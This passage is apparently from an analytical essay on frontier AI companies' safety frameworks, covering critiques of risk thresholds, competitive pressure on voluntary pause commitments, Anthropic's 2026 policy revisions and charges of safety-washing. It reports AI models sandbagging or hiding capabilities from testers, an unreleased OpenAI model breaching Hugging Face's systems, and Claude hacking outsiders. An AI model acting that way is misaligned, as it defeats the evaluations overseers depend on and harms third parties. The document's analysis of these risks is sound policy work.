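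They also doubt that a company can define the minimum set of abilities needed to cause a particular harm, as Google tries to do. A model might enable someone to engineer a pathogen because it has deep practical knowledge of biology, can learn almost any skill, or is very good at planning and delegating. Since abilities tend to improve together, a model that crosses one of a company's thresholds may also have crossed others the company didn't think to include, and safeguards designed for the first may not address the rest.

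Anthropic wrote in its policy that it did not yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial threat. Collman and colleagues object that a company could reasonably leave out a danger if it had estimated the risk and found it very small, but that poor understanding is a reason to worry more.

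The review used OpenAI's 2023 framework, and OpenAI has since answered part of this criticism. The 2025 version treats test results as a lower bound and also covers sandbagging. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it will either use a testing method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. This rule is sensible, but it depends on OpenAI noticing the sandbagging, and OpenAI gives no estimate in the framework of how often its tests would miss it.

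A related complaint was that Anthropic's policy had standards for security and release but none for training. An incident at OpenAI in 2026 supported this complaint. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had anticipated something like this in its 2025 framework, where it warned that a model able to escape its technical restrictions could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But for a model below the Critical level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment only before "large-scale internal deployment", which need not cover a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the incident had added urgency to the company's work on safeguards "across all stages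 of the training process".

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, how reliable its tests and safeguards are, and how much risk it is willing to accept. They expect honest figures to show that continued scaling is reckless, and suspect that companies avoid publishing figures for that reason. They say that readers who expect smaller disasters can still accept their criticisms of the frameworks. That is true of most of the criticisms, but the prediction about the figures depends on their view that building superintelligence with current knowledge would probably end in disaster.

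### Would the numbers mean anything?

Defenders can reply that nobody has good evidence for these probabilities. Nuclear engineers can study thousands of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable records of governments stealing advanced models or of models deceiving the people who test them. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying they give it "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

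If each of the three probabilities in the invented calculation above could be three times too high or too low, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction (3 × 3 × 3). The annual risk could then be anywhere from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 135,000, and the company's tolerance of 1 in 10,000 is well inside that range. A company that wanted to proceed could choose slightly more optimistic inputs and report that it had met its target. The precise figure might then give the public more confidence than an admission that the risk is unknown.

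Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that people would say a company's published figures were wrong, and consider that "to some extent, the whole point". Critics could then identify the input they doubted, and the company could update it as evidence came in. A good assessment should report a wide range where knowledge is poor. They add that NASA and other organisations with difficult technical problems often publish both their estimates of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which they would stop.

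This is a good answer to the claim that rough numbers are useless. It does not settle what a company should do when the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable risks, and much of the dispute is about that. Under Campos's principle, a company fails if it cannot show that the risk is low enough. The frameworks usually let it proceed if it has adopted the safeguards its leaders consider adequate. Publishing a range would make it obvious which rule the company was following, though it would not settle which rule it should follow.

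### Precise rules about the wrong thing

Defenders of flexible wording can also point out that a precise rule may measure the wrong thing. If Anthropic had applied its cutoff for the weapons-planning trial mechanically, it would have released Claude Opus 4 with the weaker protections. A company with a strict numerical rule may keep using a test after the test has stopped measuring anything important.

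But judgement can also make a company less cautious, and this is hard to detect without a number. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In August, xAI published its final framework without them. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, but outsiders can consider that possibility only because the draft was specific.

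A company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by using its judgement only to add safeguards. A score above the threshold would always trigger them, and the company could still choose to add them after a lower score. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have treated Opus 4 exactly as it did. A company would still need a way to replace a bad test, but it could promise to publish its reasons and keep the old rule in force until the new one was ready.

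### How much the companies could borrow

The companies could improve their frameworks considerably by borrowing from one another. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Group of criteria | Median | Score from copying the best text |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 percent | 75 percent |
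| Reducing risks | 21 percent | 54 percent |
| Identifying risks | 16 percent | 47 percent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 percent | 39 percent |

Governance has the most room for improvement. Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its policy, OpenAI has a board committee that can demand information from management, and G42 promises an annual external audit. Banks and nuclear operators have long used similar arrangements, so the other companies mostly have to decide to adopt them. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best existing text would earn only 39 percent, possibly because nobody has yet developed good methods for frontier AI.

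The figure of 54 percent may overstate how easy the improvement would be. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find ambitious promises easy to make because their models are less likely to trigger them. It is also much easier for a company to copy a promise to run an audit than to run a good audit.

Companies have already adopted some of what the critics wanted. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that cover all its models, which comes closer to assessing total risk than testing each model against a list does. The conclusions still tend to be words such as "low" rather than numbers. Outside rules have also had an effect. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies are expected to define measurable levels of risk. OpenAI wrote a separate framework for its legal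 duties that covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, although it no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework.

### Which objections could an edit answer?

Most of the complaints about wording are close to threshold critiques, because a company could answer them by rewriting a few sentences. OpenAI could promise to have an outside group test its safeguards before every release at the High level and to publish a summary of the results. xAI could describe its security measures. Google could again name the body that makes its decisions. These changes would take away some of the companies' freedom, but they require no scientific progress.

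Redrafting the framework would only partly fix the problem of the chief executive's power to overrule the safety advisers. OpenAI could require the board committee's approval before leadership rejects the safety advisers' advice, which would meet the objection about one person's judgement. This would not completely satisfy Coggins and colleagues, since the company could later change the document or ignore it. That part of their criticism applies to every voluntary framework, so it is a criticism of the whole approach.

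Risk tolerance is harder to classify, because adding one is a small edit but would turn a framework that lets a company proceed under uncertainty into one that may forbid it. xAI has gone part of the way by defining the harm it wants to prevent as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, though it has not said what probability of such an attack it would accept. It could add that probability in one sentence, but showing that a model meets it would require methods that may not exist. A company that took its own tolerance seriously might have to stop until they did.

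Companies can also do more about unknown risks. They could restore the kind of search OpenAI promised in 2023, let outsiders look for dangers not on the list, and apply some protections to every powerful model whatever its test results. None of this would prove that the list was complete, but no other industry can prove that either. Nuclear engineers deal with the problem partly by adding independent layers of protection, so a plant can often survive a failure nobody predicted.

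Better wording helps least with models that may deceive their testers. A framework can require companies to use wider safety margins and to assume that a model is more capable than it appears, as OpenAI's now does in some cases. But if a model becomes good enough at hiding its abilities, nobody will know how wide the margin should be. Researchers might solve this by learning to detect deception from a model's inner workings. Until they do, Collman and colleagues want companies either to stop or to explain publicly why the benefits justify a risk they cannot measure.

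## The argument that voluntary commitments give way under competition

Even a company that could measure its risks perfectly would have to decide whether to stop while its rivals carried on. Many critics expect it to carry on too, whatever it has promised. Their first reason is that strong safeguards take time. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections without halting other work, but Karnofsky thought it might need defences against state-backed attackers within about two years. He saw no way to have them ready except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

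During a long pause, rivals could win over the company's customers, researchers and investors. The company's leaders control the policy, so they could avoid this by changing the promise to pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. No regulator has to agree. While its models are far from the threshold, a company can therefore promise to pause without giving up much, then withdraw the promise when a model gets close.

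Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks their voluntary commitments almost always give way under competition. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as saying that when companies promise expensive precautions for later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". Yudkowsky, who bases this claim on memory rather than a systematic count, could recall one exception, when Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and chose Google, which had promised an ethics board.

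Competition can also make companies more careful, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This effect is plausible for safeguards that a company can add while it keeps competing, but less so for a long pause. A company that stops building new models will find it hard to keep its lead, and Amodei himself says that a company's example is most powerful when it is ahead.

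### Two companies decide whether to pause

An example shows when companies can keep a promise despite competition. Suppose that companies A and B each have a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, and each can pause or continue. The invented scores below show how much each company's leaders like each outcome, based on both profit and the risk of disaster. Higher scores are better.

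| Outcome for a company | Both willing to pause: each company's score | Both tempted to continue: each company's score | Only A willing: A's score | Only A willing: B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| It continues while its rival pauses | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It pauses while its rival continues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both companies are willing to pause, neither gains by breaking a joint pause, since that would lower its score from 4 to 3. But each is afraid of pausing alone. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, A's expected score is 4p if it pauses and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, if it continues. Pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds. A conditional promise, "we will pause if you do", can make each company confident enough to pause, and each then has its own reasons to keep the promise. Each still needs some way to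 check whether the other has paused.

If companies A and B are both tempted to continue, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or continues (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from a joint pause. A conditional promise to pause doesn't help without a penalty, because A gains by breaking it as soon as B has paused. If public anger or a fine takes two points from a company that continues after its rival has paused, continuing scores 2 and pausing scores 3, so a joint pause can last. But if a company can avoid most of the penalty by amending its policy first, it again does better by continuing.

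If only A is willing to pause, B would rather race than have both companies pause. An unconditional promise by A gives A its worst outcome and B its best. A conditional promise protects A, but B never pauses, so both companies continue. B also has no reason to accept a penalty voluntarily, so somebody else would have to impose a penalty of more than two points.

Karnofsky thinks the AI industry is closest to this last situation. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, even a perfectly drafted promise from Anthropic would not make those companies stop, which strengthens the critics' case for binding law.

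Some critics reply that companies help create the preferences they describe. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, rather than treat the lack of political will as somebody else's failure. In the example, a company that keeps telling others a pause is impossible lowers everyone's estimate of p, so a joint pause may fail even among companies that would have been willing to join it. In November 2026, Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but by then he also wanted governments and companies to control its pace.

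The industry has more than two leading companies, which makes conditional promises harder to trigger. One of Anthropic's current promises to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has good enough safety measures. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of having those measures, the chance that all five had them would be only about 33 percent (0.8^5). Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies. Karnofsky sees these promises mainly as signals of intent and expects them to do little good or harm.

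### Three escape clauses

An escape clause makes a promise conditional. It protects a careful company from having to pause alone, but it can also give the company an excuse not to pause.

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it would judge how much danger a model added as if other companies' language models did not exist, so it could not use rivals as an excuse. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, which IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a review from a policy think tank, called a "narrow case".

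Anthropic's second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the exception. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

| Clause | What a rival must do first | What the company may then do | What the company promises in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" must be scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI must be useful for stopping it | Loosen its own restrictions | To communicate with governments |
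| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | To confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk, and stay more protective |

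Under Anthropic's 2023 wording, an ordinary competitor's weak safeguards would not have allowed Anthropic to lower its own, but under the 2024 wording they could, even before the competitor had finished its model. OpenAI's clause is stricter in that the rival must have released a system. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also commits OpenAI to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's, a minimum that Anthropic's 2024 clause lacked. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, almost any safeguards would meet that minimum. The least careful company can therefore determine how far the others may lower their safeguards, which is what Anthropic had tried to prevent in 2023.

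The two later clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Anthropic justified its 2024 exception by saying that in such a case "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small". This could be true of every company at once. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 4 percent annual chance of a catastrophic attack. A second company's model adds only one percentage point, because attackers already have the first, and a third adds one more, bringing the total to 6 percent. Each of the three companies can truthfully say that it adds only one point to the risk from the other two. These additions sum to three points, but the risk would fall by six if all three companies withdrew their models.

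Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for a company that cannot influence its rivals, but a poor one for deciding what the whole industry should do. A company that uses it is also tempted to argue that its own contribution is small when it is not. GovAI gives this temptation as a reason to be wary of relying on an escape clause.

### What Anthropic rewrote in February 2026

Anthropic replaced its 2024 clause without ever using it. In version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem". It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers, so a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. It said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

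In its announcement, Anthropic said that three problems had together made the old policy unworkable. The grey zone left it with too little evidence to persuade others to act. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. And the highest levels required safeguards that one company might not be able to build alone. Anthropic knew about this last problem in 2023, but hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it mattered. It could have defined the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to comply with, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

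Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, the ASL tiers it had reserved for future models, and a promise to write a safety case once a model could do a junior researcher's job. It also redefined the AI research threshold.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards. For novel ones, it promised safeguards that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use, and said it would warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to such weapons. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

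Anthropic turned its hardest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which GovAI describes as protection against states stealing model weights. Anthropic promised to work towards these recommendations and lobby for them, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new documents are the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets non-binding goals, and the Risk Reports, due every three to six months. Each Risk Report covers every public model and some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, compare those safeguards with its recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It also added a threshold for sabotage by misaligned models with access to sensitive systems. Finally, it promised to make a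 serious effort to match any rival's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Marginal risk, meaning the risk a company's models add to what others already pose, is now a regular part of Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic judges that the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to admit when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. This is more open than a short escape clause, but the company no longer has to wait for a rival to do something specific before it can cite competition as a reason to go ahead.

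Williams and Freund point out in their GovAI analysis that Anthropic's old policy began with strong requirements, which the company could lower if rivals did not have similar ones. The new policy begins with weaker requirements, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because that uncertainty now leaves the weaker requirements in place instead of the strong ones. Anthropic must have clear or strong evidence about its competitors before either promise to delay applies.

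### Four revisions in three months

Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times by July. None of the revisions restored the general promise to pause, and they did not consistently tighten or loosen the policy.

Version 3.1, of 2 April, reworded the AI research threshold and added that Anthropic might pause in cases its promises did not cover. Version 3.0 had called for separate internal reviewers to comment on Risk Reports, but version 3.1 only requires the company to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which it may use to improve the report.

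Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promised the trust regular briefings. A body other than management can now start a review, but the trust still cannot veto a change to the policy.

Version 3.3, of 26 May, rewrote the threshold for novel biological weapons and adjusted the rules for reporting on new models between Risk Reports. Version 3.4, of 8 July, changed the AI research threshold again and made several changes to the rules for Risk Reports. The company must now disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a report. A report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and outside reviewers may each examine a different part of it.

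The July version also reduced the number of employees entitled to see the complete report. Anthropic had promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance, and expected them to object if the public version left out too much. It now promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. The employees who see the complete report can still object to omissions, but management now has more control over who those employees are.

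Anthropic lists the changes in each version of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore follow the revisions, but they can't prevent them.

### A promise the company could withdraw

Critics of version 3.0 object that a promise was never a commitment if a company can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has made this argument at length, partly because Anthropic staff had described the old policy to him as binding. Yet he thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He also thinks the company should never have published it, and that people should hold Anthropic responsible for breaking it.

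Mowshowitz takes a similar position. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rules, and writes that almost nobody wants it to pause just because it once said it would. He complains that others had relied on the promise, so breaking it makes future agreements harder among companies and between companies and governments. He wants Anthropic to stop calling its plans commitments and suggests that it instead say what it is "intending" to do.

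He also objects that the 2024 clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had reached a threshold or was about to, while the new policy lets Anthropic be the first to cross without the safeguards it recommends to the industry. The first company's contribution to the risk may not be small. In the invented example of marginal risk, it adds four percentage points rather than one. Anthropic's promise to delay partly answers this objection, but it applies only to the AI research threshold and only if Anthropic has a clear lead.

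Karnofsky had complained that people treated every loosening of the policy as dishonourable, which made mistakes hard to correct. Mowshowitz replies that the promise worked because breaking it would provoke public anger. In the two-company example, that anger is the penalty that deters a company from continuing after its rival has paused. If critics judged each change only on its merits, as Karnofsky wants, companies could fix bad rules more easily, but they could also drop good ones more easily.

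Chris Painter of METR thought Anthropic was right to emphasise public reporting, but he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that required a pause would have created such a moment, but a Risk Report that rates the danger somewhat higher than the last one did may not.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky replies that the old promise was already doing harm. He says it created pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds. When safeguards were out of reach, it also left staff able only to attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or to make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He thinks the Roadmap gives them goals they can meet.

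He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve much. He expects that if the company stopped while still in the grey zone, it would look alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He compares the situation to a race in which the leader is the most credible person to propose a draw, since a runner who has dropped out has less to offer.

Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which a company would be right to pause alone, and has privately written some of them down. But he does not think he could define them well enough to promise a pause now, because they depend on the politics and evidence at the time. Critics can fairly answer that this leaves the decision to the people with the most to lose from a pause.

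Anthropic could have kept the old promise and used its escape clause when necessary. Karnofsky objected that staff would then have had to follow two incompatible plans, one based on what was achievable and the other on what would make the risk very low. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could abandon a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to explain the change in advance.

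GovAI's Williams and Freund were rather negative about the policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They say Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and rely on its escape clause, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. They also value the information about internal models, which no other leading company publishes in a structured way, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

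But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention. If Anthropic instead admits a high risk in a report and justifies the release, that will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework". They are not even sure the company would pause if it failed to meet the modest commitments it still makes unconditionally.

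Williams and Freund would have liked more of those commitments. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap, or required board approval before releasing a model above a certain level of ability. These measures would burden the company far less than an indefinite pause, so rivals' behaviour is a weaker reason for leaving them out.

### Did the critics predict this?

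The revision fits the critics' prediction well. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within about two years, so the promise was becoming harder to keep. The company kept the safeguards it had already put in place and turned those that were too burdensome into recommendations. It also gave competition as the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

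Hubinger, who defended the old policy, has also become less confident. He had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. According to Mowshowitz, the market probability was near zero by April 2026. Hubinger now thinks people should put less weight on the original theory, which depended on governments turning the promises into law.

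Critics who attribute the revision to competition still have to explain why Anthropic gave up the promise before any model had triggered a pause, and why it took on reporting duties that its rivals did not have. They can answer that reporting burdens a company less than a pause would, and that a quiet change just before a release would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation. Both points are plausible, but the second implies that reputation still influences what the company does.

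Both sides can cite Anthropic's November declaration that it had met its AI research threshold as evidence. Karnofsky had argued that staff would find it easier to make honest judgements if a crossing did not automatically force a pause, and nine months later the company declared a crossing. Critics can say that the declaration was easier to make because it had less serious consequences. Both sides are describing the same effect, but they disagree about whether greater honesty is worth losing the automatic pause.

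Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about correcting flaws in the design, but Anthropic's text and Kaplan's remark put more weight on competition than he does. The timing also complicates his account. Karnofsky began to argue for the change in February 2025, but in the version that took effect that May, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment. A company may keep its current rules while it debates new ones, and the board approved the change only shortly before publication. But readers of the May version could not have known that the person leading work on the policy wanted to remove its central promise.

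When a rule gives staff a reason to hide a problem, an organisation can remove the penalty or have someone independent do the measuring. Anthropic removed the penalty. It had some reason not to rely on outside reviewers, since no well-established organisations did this work and it treated external review as an experiment. That is a reason to build up independent review, but it does not show that the promise to pause was a mistake.

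Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new policy, offers a better defence of the design account. Thomas considers the policies a partial success as a testbed for regulation because, before anyone had written precise thresholds into law, companies found that setting them years in advance worked badly. Thomas accepts that Anthropic presented its early promises as much firmer than they turned out to be, and that it deserves criticism for this.

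On balance, the revision confirms a limited version of the critics' prediction. Anthropic would not keep an open-ended promise to pause alone once its leaders believed that rivals would continue. Calling the promise a design error does not refute the critics, because they had largely pointed out the same error. Anthropic had made a promise on its own that made sense to its leaders only if other companies did the same. The revision does not confirm the broader claim that voluntary commitments fail whenever they are a burden, since Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards despite the burden they imposed.

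Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that seriously hurt the company. Anthropic has since slowed down in some ways. For example, Eadicicco (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had halted the general release of new advanced models. No framework had obliged Anthropic in advance to slow down, so outsiders could not have counted on it doing so.

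The objection therefore applies to the whole approach rather than to any threshold. Better wording can make a promise clearer, and a conditional promise can help companies that already want to pause together, but neither will restrain a company that prefers to race. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. GovAI concludes that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

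## The charge of safety-washing and of standing in for regulation

Anthropic's general promise to pause earned the company goodwill for more than two years before it dropped the promise. Some critics think goodwill was always the main purpose of such promises. They call this safety-washing, which means presenting conduct as safer than it is in order to gain trust, staff or lighter regulation. The charge usually combines three claims that need different evidence.

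One charge is that company leaders never meant to keep their promises. Internal messages would be the best evidence. Without them, people have to infer motives from what a company is willing to give up. Another charge is that the frameworks mislead readers, whatever the leaders intended. To support it, a critic has to show what readers reasonably believed, that the belief was wrong, and ideally that somebody acted on it. The last charge is that frameworks displace stronger rules, for example because lawmakers copy them instead of passing something tougher. To support that, a critic has to compare what governments did with what they would have done without the frameworks.

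A company can be guilty of one of these charges without the others. For example, sincere leaders can overstate how firm a promise is, and a misleading document may not influence any legislature.

### The name "responsible scaling"

In 2023, Campos argued that even the name "responsible scaling" was misleading because it implies that the company will keep scaling, when an honest risk assessment might conclude that it should stop for years. He proposed the name "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

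Campos also thought the documents expressed too much confidence. Anthropic had already described adequate protections for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, while writing that it was still working out the biological threats. He asked whether any finding from that work could lead the company to abandon its plan and stop for two years.

He wanted every such policy to begin with a warning that companies had made these promises alone, in the middle of a race, that nobody could show the promises were sufficient, and that governments should not adopt them as law. The warning would then refer readers to a separate list of measures that would be sufficient. Otherwise, he expected companies to push for a weak version of the policies, and lawmakers to accept it because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. Lawmakers would struggle to tell a weak policy from an ambitious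 one, since the differences were in the details and nobody had quantified the risk.

The complaint about the name has less force now. OpenAI and Google never adopted the name, and METR's later survey uses the neutral term "frontier AI safety policies". In February 2026, Anthropic did part of what Campos had asked for by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The current policy shows that Anthropic doesn't think its own measures would be enough.

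### What staff told outsiders

The better evidence that people were misled concerns how firm the old policy was. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Habryka had been asking about an earlier, vaguer promise that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. By his account, the employees disputed that promise but said the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

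His memory of private conversations would be weak evidence on its own, but Mowshowitz reproduces a similar public exchange. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would "actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the promise to pause, and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He now says he was only describing the policy's conditions, not predicting that they would stay the same.

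Habryka replied with an analogy about LessWrong, the website he runs. Suppose a user asks how likely the site is to share private messages, and he answers that the privacy policy clearly commits it never to do so. If he changed the policy a week later and shared the messages, the user would feel deceived, even though his answer had described the policy accurately.

Habryka's argument is stronger. Someone who asks when a company would pause wants to know what it will do, and Hubinger did not hint that Anthropic's leaders might change the conditions. But the policy stated that Anthropic could revise it, so careful readers had some warning. The exchange is poor evidence of deliberate deception. Hubinger helped draft the policy and may have believed what he wrote. Habryka also exempts Karnofsky from his criticism, saying that Karnofsky had consistently described a weaker commitment.

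It is harder to show that people acted on the promise. The LessWrong user aysja wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what to whom. Mowshowitz quotes one example from Ruben Bloom, who said Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, as a reason to worry less. After Anthropic abandoned that idea, Bloom said, the scaling policy became the new reason.

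In another of Habryka's examples, people told him that the United States had to build powerful AI before China did. When he answered that China would steal the model, they said Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it had to be possible. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that such security was not achievable. Another participant, who had spent time with people funding and researching this kind of security, could not remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy. So the policy probably misled some people about how firm it was, but there is much less evidence about how much this changed what they did.

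### Where the safety field put its effort

Habryka's larger complaint is that the frameworks displaced efforts to win immediate limits on AI. In about 2023, people working on AI safety could campaign for limits such as caps on the computing power used in training, or they could ask companies and governments to agree to act later if models became dangerous. Under the second plan, evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research would test whether models had become dangerous, and people inside companies and governments would write the commitments on how to respond. Habryka estimates that around 60 percent of the field's talent and funding went into this plan, and he considers the effort a huge waste.

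The figure is his impression, and other participants disputed it. One replied that many researchers had been studying misalignment itself, and that METR and Apollo had moved away from this plan at least a year earlier. Another pointed out that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments, and that evaluations are useful for other reasons. Two more disagreed about how many people METR had drawn away from other safety work. A METR employee thought only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time technical jobs in AI safety, while the other listed fourteen people with some earlier connection to the field. Any estimate of the total depends heavily on which of these people it includes.

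Habryka also wrote that no company or country had signed up to if-then commitments, which is too strong. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the agreement is much weaker than it sounds.

Even if 60 percent is right, the effort was wasted only if the alternative would have worked better. Habryka thinks politicians have shown more interest in direct measures, such as making developers liable for harm or halting data centre construction, than in conditional rules. One participant had seen almost no political interest in slowing AI immediately, and more in rules based on evaluations. The laws passed so far fit the participant's account better, although they might have been different if more people had campaigned for direct limits.

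### Nine complaints and a list of sacrifices

The question of sincerity came up most directly in an October 2026 exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on California's SB 53 for the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed nine of Anthropic's actions and asked what kind of company it was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the list.

Four of the items were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up its research. Claude now "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Two were about frameworks. Calvin objected to version 3.0 of the scaling policy, and wrote that Anthropic had been the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

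The other three concerned Anthropic's dealings with government. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said that a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, had caused the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. It later backed away from this explanation. After an agreement between AI companies and the White House, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". It also circulated a draft federal bill that would override parts of state law.

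Amodei replied in public and at length. He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for the industry to slow its pace. He defended the changes to the frameworks as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. Then he gave his own list of things that had cost the company money or political support:

- supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version than the one that passed
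- very strict filters on biology
- delaying the release of Mythos
- an essay calling for stronger AI policy
- a clash with the US Department of War
- support for export controls on chips, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- long public reports on its models
- a recent contribution of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund

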